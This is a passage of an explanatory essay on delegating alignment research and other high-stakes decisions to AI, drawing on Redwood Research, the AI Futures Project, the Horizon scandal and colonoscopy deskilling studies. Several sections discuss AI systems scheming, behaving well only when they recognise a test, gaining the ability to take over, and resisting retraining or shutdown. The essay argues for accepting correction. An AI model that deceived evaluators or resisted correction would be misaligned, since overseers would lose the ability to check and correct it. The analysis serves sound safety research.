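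Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. Still, the same Claude model did very well when it had a score to improve and badly when it didn't. A developer that saw only results from scored tasks could easily delegate too much.

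### Safety evidence that shares a flaw

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could mislead developers even if no AI is scheming. Developers can't safely test a powerful system where it could do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide what each result implies and combine the results into one estimate of the danger.

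Suppose each of the ten reassuring papers from the earlier example was twice as likely to be reassuring if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If a developer starts with a 20% chance that the system is scheming and the papers are independent, that chance falls to about 0.02%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten is false. If so, they would have been just as reassuring about a schemer. Allowing for that possibility, the chance of scheming is about 5%, roughly 200 times higher, and another hundred papers of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

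Human researchers also share assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". The mistake was tolerable because later experiments corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems can also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. And they may produce far more papers than anyone can read carefully.

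Some researchers have become less worried about having to get alignment right the first time, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, because companies release many successive models and can learn from each. Working in small steps helps if mistakes show up while they are still minor, but it helps less if nobody can tell a wrong safety estimate from a right one until a system is capable enough for the difference to matter.

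### Debate and weaker judges

Researchers hope to get reliable verdicts from judges who know less than the systems they judge. In *debate*, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a weaker judge. If the claim rests on a chain of 20 steps, the system arguing against it points to the step it disputes, and the judge rules only on that step.

The method depends on the opponent finding the flaw. Suppose the judge assesses 90% of individual steps correctly. If the opponent always finds the flaw, the judge rejects 90% of flawed arguments. But if the opponent has the same blind spots as the system it is criticising, it might find the flaw only half the time and attack a sound step the other half. The judge would then reject only 50% of flawed arguments.

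Safety estimates pose a further problem for debate, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because debate suits arguments in which each step follows from the last. In the example of the ten papers, each paper may be correct on its own, and the error lies in treating them as independent. The opponent then has no single faulty paper to show the judge. It would have to persuade the judge about how the papers' uncertainties are related, and human experts might also disagree about that. Breaking a question into smaller ones still helps if each is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often this is true in alignment research.

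In related work on weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a stronger model on a weaker model's answers to see whether it can outperform the weaker model. They measure the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers. If the weaker model is 60% accurate, and the stronger model reaches 80% when trained on the weaker model's answers but would reach 90% when trained on correct ones, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap. Leike cites this as a part of alignment research where progress can be measured. But calculating the gap requires correct answers, so researchers can't use this measure to test whether the method works on questions that nobody can answer.

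Chen and colleagues tried something similar on a leading model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, to reduce all ten faults at once. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

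This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help correct a stronger one. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities. Sonnet was also optimizing for scores on audits of this kind, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. The experiment didn't test whether a weaker model could judge a stronger one's research.

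### What full deference would involve

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers going much further. *Full deference* means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing other serious risks and making strategic decisions. People would trust the systems for everything and could no longer contain them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. A developer could also defer on only some tasks, for example by leaving experiments to AI while people still decided when to build a more capable system.

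The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which systems are good enough to make their successors wiser and more aligned than themselves. In the earlier example, each generation had a 5% chance of going wrong. If each generation instead halves the risk for the next, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that all ten generations go well rises from about 60% to 90%. About half of the remaining risk then comes from the first generation.

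After the handover, the systems would have to meet several conditions at every stage:

- they don't seek power for themselves, and they let a chosen group of people correct them;
- they do good work on alignment even where nobody can check it;
- they make sound strategic decisions, including when to delay more capable AI;
- they deal with outside dangers in time, such as a less careful developer.

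Redwood Research suggests aiming for systems with about the judgement of the top human experts. It would hand over to systems barely capable enough for the job, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. These barely capable systems could still work more than 30 times as fast as people. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. An obvious way to miss it would be to start with a system that has a slightly wrong idea of alignment, because that system would use its idea to decide whether its successor was an improvement.

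Given a good start, the essay tentatively puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks at over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. This figure is a judgement, and the essay assumes that someone else has dealt with scheming and anything else that would make tests misleading. If there were a 20% chance that the systems were scheming, and scheming meant failure, a 90% chance of success would fall to 72%. Redwood Research itself thinks that most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare would come from scheming, so the essay leaves out most of the risk for the developers most likely to follow its advice.

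Redwood Research thinks full deference to AI is probably the best available strategy for a developer that is in a great hurry and can't buy more time, though it doesn't argue for this in the essay. This is a strong form of the comparative argument, but Redwood also says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that having more time would be much better.

The developer must then decide how long to prepare. Suppose it has four months before a careless rival catches up. Preparation makes the first systems more trustworthy but leaves them less time to work. With invented figures:

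| Months of preparation | Chance the first systems are good enough | Chance they then finish in time | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 98% | 69% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 77% |
| 3 | 86% | 92% | 79% |
| 4 | 90% | 30% | 27% |

Three months of preparation is best here, because fast systems need little time and the developer gains more by spending most of its lead on getting the first ones right. In reality, nobody knows how to fill in the second column. Redwood Research says it is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that deference would go well. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what would count as good enough.

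### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a paper from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. A *trust handoff* lets AI systems reach a position where they could do grave harm if they chose. A *decision handoff* lets them make the decisions in practice, even if a person still signs off on them. A programmer makes a small trust handoff when she uses code in which an AI could have hidden a security flaw without her noticing, and a small decision handoff when she accepts whatever design the AI suggests.

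A trust handoff requires evidence that the systems won't betray people. A decision handoff also requires evidence that they have the right goals and judge well. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate might be completely honest and always obey the board, yet take larger risks than its members would like.

A trust handoff can also happen without anyone noticing. In the AI 2027 scenario, company leaders and politicians keep issuing orders, and the AI systems keep obeying them, for months after the systems could have taken over. Keeping a person in charge of every decision would therefore not prevent a trust handoff. The AI Futures Project expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early and let them make decisions too late, though it isn't confident of this.

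One commenter objected that the idea of a trust handoff is vague. A company's employees could together destroy the company, but nobody says its shareholders have handed over trust. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is and whether power is held by one AI or by many competing ones. These questions are probably better for comparing real plans, because each concerns a feature that comes in degrees and that a developer can change.

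The sharpest disagreement was over when a trust handoff is justified. The AI Futures Project had written that, to a first approximation, people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AI. A commenter who had worked on the Redwood essay thought this a poor approximation. The commenter argued that it may well be a good idea to hand over trust while there is still a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives are worse. Another participant replied that people should "hold the line", arguing that a handoff to untrustworthy AI may be likely but that this doesn't make it reasonable or good. This participant added that the original essay had allowed for worse alternatives, and that the two did not disagree much in substance.

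The difference still matters, because each developer's alternatives depend partly on what the others do. Suppose a developer thinks that handing oversight to its AI now has a 60% chance of going well, and that if it holds back, a rival will hand over instead, with a 40% chance of going well. Going first looks better, and the rival may believe the same with the roles reversed. Both would prefer an agreement to wait until the chance was 90%. The commenter is right about what a single developer should do if no agreement is possible. But if developers come to regard early handoffs as reasonable, an agreement becomes harder to reach.

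The best option for a developer may not be the best for everyone else. Redwood Research imagines company leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk that AI takes over, than a 20% chance with no such risk. If the second option means that several countries build it safely together, most people would choose it.

### Can predictability replace verification?

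Because nobody can verify that a system is aligned, one proposal from 2026 would require something easier. It divides the work into deciding what counts as misalignment and testing systems for it. AI can already do much of the testing, because people can compare the results with a stated standard. Deciding on the standard is harder to delegate, because general principles never settle every case. Officials who apply rules face the same problem and need some discretion. On this view, people could let an AI use such discretion without first proving that it is aligned, as long as it can handle cases the rules don't settle, treats unusual cases predictably, and lets people correct it.

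Correction is the most valuable of these conditions. A hospital can let a new doctor make decisions before it knows how good she is, if patients can get a second opinion and the hospital can change her duties. A developer could similarly let an AI propose new definitions of deception, then test them on past cases and withdraw the ones that work badly.

But the conditions don't remove the need to verify. A system that always excused deceptions that pleased users would be perfectly predictable and still make mistakes. Its developer would also need evidence that it would stay predictable in situations unlike the tests, which again means inferring behaviour on unchecked cases from behaviour on checked ones. People can correct only the errors they find. If an AI wrongly approves 50 of every 1,000 systems and people notice ten of those errors, it will keep making the other 40, however willingly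 it accepts correction. People would notice even fewer errors if the AI behaved well only when it recognised a test.

The proposal works best for decisions that people can review and reverse. It would not justify letting an AI redefine alignment for a successor that nobody could switch off.

### Why an AI should accept correction

An AI with good values must also compare its judgement with people's when they want to retrain it or switch it off and it thinks they are wrong. If Redwood Research deferred to AI systems, it would want them to remain *corrigible*, meaning that they follow the orders of some chosen group, are honest with that group, and don't interfere with the group's ability to change them. Redwood considers such systems less risky than ones that simply pursue what they think is good.

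The argument for accepting human correction holds even if people are no wiser than the AI. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI's values are good. If they are good, letting people wrongly correct it does 1 unit of harm. If they are bad, resisting correction does 100. The expected harm is then 0.9 units from accepting correction and 10 from resisting it. Resisting is better only if the chance of good values is above 99%. An AI might be that confident, but an AI with bad values could be just as confident, and nobody outside could tell the two apart. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its 2026 constitution for Claude: training is imperfect, and people can't yet verify whether a model's values are good enough for it to act without their oversight.

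The argument depends on mistaken resistance to correction doing more harm than mistaken correction. People who wrongly switch off a good system can usually turn it on again, while a bad system that prevents its own correction may leave them no second chance. The difference is smaller if the people in control would themselves do something irreversible, such as use the AI to seize power. They may not have better values than the AI either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher finds it close to a toss-up whether to prefer what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what an average person would want. It therefore matters who can correct the AI, but the Redwood essay leaves open who should have that power.

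An AI that accepts correction can still refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong, as long as it doesn't try to stop people from retraining it. But accepting correction isn't evidence that its values are good, because a scheming system would do the same until it was strong enough to resist.

### Slowing down as another option

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, told Transformer that people have no better options than automated alignment research "if progress speeds up". Proposals to pace AI development are meant to prevent that speedup. If developers can slow down together, they no longer have to choose between handing this work to AI in a hurry and letting someone else do so less carefully.

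In the example with the four-month lead, the best plan had a 79% chance of success. Suppose an agreement to slow down adds eight months, and the developer prepares for ten months and leaves two for the AI systems. If preparation gives the first systems a 97% chance of being good enough, the plan has a 93% chance of success. If preparation can raise the first systems' chance only to 90%, because researchers have run out of ways to evaluate them, the plan has an 86% chance. If the rival ignores the agreement, the developer may gain nothing. The value of a slowdown therefore depends on who joins it and on whether researchers can use the time to make more of the work checkable.

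In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith asks when a limited amount of restraint would do the most good. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower humanity, given people's precautions. A pause at that stage would let researchers use the AI's help without having to trust its motives. In the next stage, which he calls the "spicy zone", people are safe only if the systems choose not to take over. In the AI Futures Project's terms, entering the spicy zone is a trust handoff.

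The sweet spot may not exist, since systems might become dangerous before they become very useful to alignment researchers, or it might be so narrow that developers pass through it in weeks. Carlsmith also admits that a plan to race there and then slow down invites doubt about whether anyone would slow down in time. Developers who slow down earlier would have less capable AI to help them, but they would get practice at coordinating and build the institutions that a later slowdown needs.

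Redwood Research would use the available time differently depending on how much there is. With only a little time, developers should spend most of it working with the most capable systems they can make reasonably safe. With around ten years, they should slow down throughout and save some of the time for the last stage before deference. With several decades, they could stop much earlier and look for ways to reduce the risk without relying on AI, such as enhancing human intelligence. But during any delay, people will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and some other danger might arrive first.

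## Why the best available option may still be unacceptable

Being the best available option isn't enough to justify delegating a decision to an AI. A hospital may be right that its software is the least error-prone reader it can get, and a developer may be right that its AI is the best judge of the next AI. But all the options may be bad, or the people affected may have no way to contest a wrong decision. Delegating may also ruin the alternatives, and whoever listed the options may have wanted the AI to be chosen.

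### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen criticised believing whichever explanation best accounts for the evidence. People can compare only the explanations they have thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. Suppose a doctor has three diagnoses in mind, with probabilities of 30%, 10% and 5%. The first is three times as likely as the second but still probably wrong, and there is a 55% chance that the patient has something the doctor hasn't considered. The doctor needs some reason to think the right diagnosis is on her list before she believes the best one on it.

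Similarly, the best of the delegates a hospital compares may still be poor. But van Fraassen's argument is about belief, and people can withhold belief more easily than they can avoid a decision. The doctor can leave the diagnosis open, but she still has to decide whether to treat the patient. If the disease kills quickly and the treatment for the first diagnosis is harmless, she should give that treatment even though the diagnosis is probably wrong. The bad-lot argument is therefore a good reason not to call an AI reliable just because it beat the alternatives, but a weaker reason not to use it.

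Regulators often set minimum standards that a product must meet even if it is better than every alternative. An airliner's manufacturer must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which American and European regulators usually take to mean a chance of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer can't get a less safe design approved by pointing out that driving is more dangerous. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration requires substantial evidence that a new drug works, even when no other treatment exists.

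The best reply to the bad-lot objection is that if someone has to decide, refusing the best option means choosing a worse one. Drug regulators partly accept this. The FDA's expanded access programme lets seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug if they have no satisfactory alternative and the possible benefit justifies the risk. The drug remains unapproved, and its maker still has to complete the trials. A hospital could likewise use software to clear a queue of unread scans for six months without claiming that the software met the usual standard.

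Minimum standards can also improve the options. For the earlier hospital with a long queue of unread scans, the fallback was worth −40 and software that was right 80% of the time was worth −10, so using the software was better. Suppose the vendor could raise the accuracy to 95%, making the software worth 5, but won't if the hospital buys it anyway. If the hospital refuses anything below 90%, it gets 5 if the vendor improves the software and −40 if the vendor gives up. Refusing is then better if the vendor is more than two-thirds likely to improve the software, leaving aside the harm to patients who wait.

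The reply that nothing better is available works when every way of refusing, including waiting or doing less, is worse than the flawed option. Pilots in the last seconds before a collision are in that position, and a hospital that has tried and failed to hire radiologists may be too. The reply doesn't work when refusing leaves people about as safe as they were, as when a developer leaves a new model switched off. A criminal court can also refuse, by acquitting when the evidence of guilt isn't good enough, even if theft is the most likely explanation anyone has offered.

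### Who answers for an AI's mistakes

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither could have foreseen. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them for those things, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so nobody is responsible.

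Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined one that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, its commander didn't choose this target, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths, so armies should not use such weapons. His argument would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

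Critics reply that the commander chose to use an unpredictable weapon. Someone who drives with faulty brakes is responsible for the crash, even if she couldn't have predicted where it would happen. The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society can set a limit on how often a weapon may fail, as it does for other engineered products. If the weapon fails more often than that, the people who built or used it are to blame. If it stays within the limit, the remaining deaths may be nobody's fault, like a rare fatal reaction to a properly tested drug. It would be strange to accept more deaths just so that someone could be blamed for each one.

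This reply is persuasive about blame, but it works only if someone has set a minimum standard and can be held to it. People may also need more than someone to blame or compensation. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish several responsibility gaps, one of which arises when no one can explain a decision to the people it affects. A man denied bail needs to know why while the court can still change its mind, and compensation years later is a poor substitute for that explanation.

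People who delegate may also want to be less responsible. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology by giving more than 5,600 people a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The mosquito net was the default. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to an AI in some groups and to another participant in others. The other participant's own choice would then count for both of them. Anyone who delegated would not learn the outcome.

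In the first study, of 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. The second study used larger samples chosen to match the German and American populations, and the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person. Some of these participants made a hypothetical choice, while for the others the researchers carried out about one in ten of the donations. Everyone also rated how well AI makes such decisions, from 1 to 5.

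| Delegate on offer | Consequences | Share who delegated | Average rating of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Real | 29.7% | 2.81 |
| AI | Hypothetical | 25.9% | 2.63 |
| Another person | Real | 15.9% | 2.47 |
| Another person | Hypothetical | 20.7% | 2.47 |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person. They also raised people's opinion of AI, but only when people had the option of delegating to one. Hüholt and Szech infer that some participants persuaded themselves that the AI was capable to justify leaving the decision to it. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would decide better, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. Participants had no information about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves.

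The rise in the ratings was small, and most people made the decision themselves. The human delegate was an ordinary participant, so the result may not apply to a choice between software and a specialist. But the experiment is a reason to be cautious when someone claims that an AI will make fewer mistakes, particularly if that person would be glad to be rid of the decision. A hospital can reduce the problem by having someone else run the comparison.

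### The Post Office Horizon cases

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting program made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office often accused the subpostmasters who ran the branches. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, on evidence from a system that turned out to be faulty.

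Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales could not use computer evidence unless they showed that the computer had been working properly. Critics said this rule could make prosecutions fail on technicalities, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby notes that this presumption speeds up litigation and helps courts avoid examining the technology.

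In principle the subpostmasters could have rebutted the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records needed to do so. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) reports that earlier challenges to Horizon failed, and that its faults came to light only because subpostmasters sued as a group. They won in 2019, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the remaining convictions.

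Once a court had ruled out a software fault, it could explain a shortfall only by theft or carelessness. The true explanation was no longer on the list, so the court was choosing from a "bad lot" in van Fraassen's sense.

A program that is right nearly all the time can still be wrong about most of the people it incriminates. Suppose that in a year it wrongly reports shortfalls at 50 of 10,000 branches and correctly reports them at 25 others. It is right about 99.5% of the branches, but two-thirds of the subpostmasters under suspicion have lost nothing. A court that relied on the program's overall record would convict many innocent people.

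The Ministry of Justice has blamed the injustices on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading courts. This is true, but the presumption determines who suffers when evidence is missing. If prosecutors have to show that a system is reliable, they risk losing the case by withholding its fault records, whereas under the presumption the defendant is more likely to lose.

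Courts can't reasonably demand proof that every phone and email server works, so the comparative argument has some force here too. The ministry has suggested distinguishing ordinary digital evidence, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. Courts could then admit the messages as before and require proof that the software's conclusions are reliable. National Law Review describes a proposed American rule of this kind for AI-generated evidence. Whoever offered the evidence would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed the proposal in May.

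In England and Wales, the presumption was still in force in March 2026, almost a year after the ministry's call for evidence on it had closed. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, backed an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. In the House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament as *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), peers discussed a more limited change through the rules of criminal procedure, which one said would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system. The bill became law on 8 May 2026.

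Horizon was a conventional program, so experts with access could find its faults. AI systems may be harder to challenge. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, points out that even a software expert may struggle to explain how an algorithm works, and that some systems keep learning. An accused person with full access to such a system might still be unable to show why it was wrong.

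### How delegation weakens the fallback

A hospital that delegates to an AI usually assumes that its doctors could take the work back. A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, casts some doubt on this. Budzyń and colleagues carried out the study at four Polish centres, and Zhou (2025) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

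The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

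The doctors may have got used to letting the software direct their attention. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people's eyes moved less when they watched colonoscopy videos with such software. But the researchers did not randomly assign the periods before and after, so something else may have changed. Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can affect how many growths they find. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation or a change in the patient mix could also explain the drop.

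The drop is harder to explain away because the later group of patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly. But the study didn't establish that patients came to harm. The doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and they found cancer in 1.2% of examinations instead of 0.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhou called for prospective trials, and Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since run one in Norway to study the skills doctors lose and gain, described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026).

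If doctors do lose skill, the AI will look more valuable than it is. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* also reports that the Polish doctors found adenomas in about 25% of the examinations in which they used the software. A hospital that compared this with their current unassisted rate of 22.4% would credit the software with an improvement of about 3 points. If it used their original rate of 28.4% instead, it would see a loss of about 3 points. Either difference could be due to chance, but the choice of baseline matters in the same way when the differences are real.

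The loss can build up over several decisions. Suppose again that a correct reading is worth 10 and a wrong one −90. A hospital's doctors are right 95% of the time, worth 5 per scan on average, and its software is right 92% of the time, worth 2. The hospital sensibly keeps the doctors in charge and gives them the software as an aid. After five years, the doctors' unaided accuracy has fallen to 90%, worth 0, so the hospital hands the readings to the software. After another five years without practice, the doctors are right only 80% of the time, worth −10. The hospital would now accept any software that was right more than 80% of the time, although it would once have demanded 95%.

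Each decision was correct given the options at the time, yet the hospital has gone from 5 per scan to 2 and would do far worse if the software failed. As the doctors become less accurate, the fallback loses value and the threshold for delegating drops. More delegation then makes the doctors even less accurate. AI developers could get into the same position if their researchers stopped doing alignment research and gradually lost the ability to notice when an AI did it badly.

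The best reply is that people give up skills all the time and are often right to. Few sailors can navigate by the stars, and this rarely leads to deaths. If software is much better than doctors ever were and rarely fails, a hospital may not need doctors who can match it. But the hospital has to count the lost skill as a disadvantage when it first decides, because a later comparison will not include it.

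A hospital can also accept some extra errors to preserve its doctors' skill. Suppose its software is right 98% of the time and its doctors are right 95% of the time. If doctors read a random tenth of the scans alone, the hospital will make about three more errors per 1,000 scans than if the software read them all. But it will still have people who can take over, and an up-to-date measure of how good they are. For a similar reason, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often.

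### Who decides that there is no alternative

Whoever draws up the list of options may benefit from keeping it short. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change in the law on computer evidence so that it could bring prosecutions more easily. It then owned the Horizon computer system, claimed to be the victim of the thefts and prosecuted the accused. An error in Horizon put the Post Office's money and reputation at risk, along with the subpostmasters' liberty.

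Even an honest institution may choose badly if other people bear the losses. Suppose replacing doctors with software saves a hospital 4 units of money per scan, but the extra missed cancers cause harm worth an average of 6 per scan. The hospital pays 1 of this in compensation, and patients bear the other 5. The hospital gains 3, but the hospital and its patients together lose 2. The software is the best available option for the hospital, and the comparison is misleading only because it leaves out the patients' losses.

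The list of options may also leave out those that would cost the chooser money. A hospital that says it must choose between software and unread scans may have ruled out paying radiologists more or sharing them with another hospital. An AI developer may say that a rival will release a dangerous system if it waits, although its own haste is one reason the rival is hurrying.

However, an interested party can still be right. A hospital's managers know more than anyone about its budget and vacancies, and radiologists who oppose the software have jobs at stake. Rejecting every claim from someone with an interest would leave almost nobody to listen to. It is more useful to ask what it would cost to make a rejected option available and who would pay. If a hospital could keep its radiologists for another $2 million a year, it has an alternative, and its patients and funders can say whether it is worth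 the money.

Regulation addresses only part of the problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
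- stop the system safely.

The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as helping judges apply the law, and the later one is for AI in products other EU safety laws already cover.

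Article 14 doesn't require a company to show that its system is the best option or that it considered alternatives. The overseer usually works for the organisation that uses the system, so the power to override the system helps an accused person only if the overseer chooses to use that power. It also does little good if the overseer can no longer tell when the system is wrong. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) add in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* that EU law leaves most risk assessment to the companies themselves and doesn't require them to consult the people affected.

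Surveys give some idea of what those people would say. Kieslich and colleagues asked 488 Germans about using AI for legal advice and for settling disputes, and found that respondents weighed the risks against the benefits. They also cite a German survey of 71 uses of AI, in which people rated using it to decide legal cases as very risky and of little benefit to society. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, but 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. People may therefore be more willing to accept AI for a narrow task like reading Katz's mammograms, though those who want AI used in screening may not agree to screening without a doctor.

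People's answers also depend on whether they would make the decision or be affected by it. Hüholt and Szech describe a study of imaginary layoffs in which the people affected preferred that a human decide, while those who delegated to AI mainly wanted relief from responsibility. A survey of managers could therefore find much more support for AI than a survey of their employees.

Low public approval doesn't show that an AI is less accurate, and patients might reject the reader that would save more of them. But a hospital that offers women only the software can't tell whether they accept it or just have no alternative. It could find out by telling them how often each reader misses a cancer and letting them choose who reads their scans.
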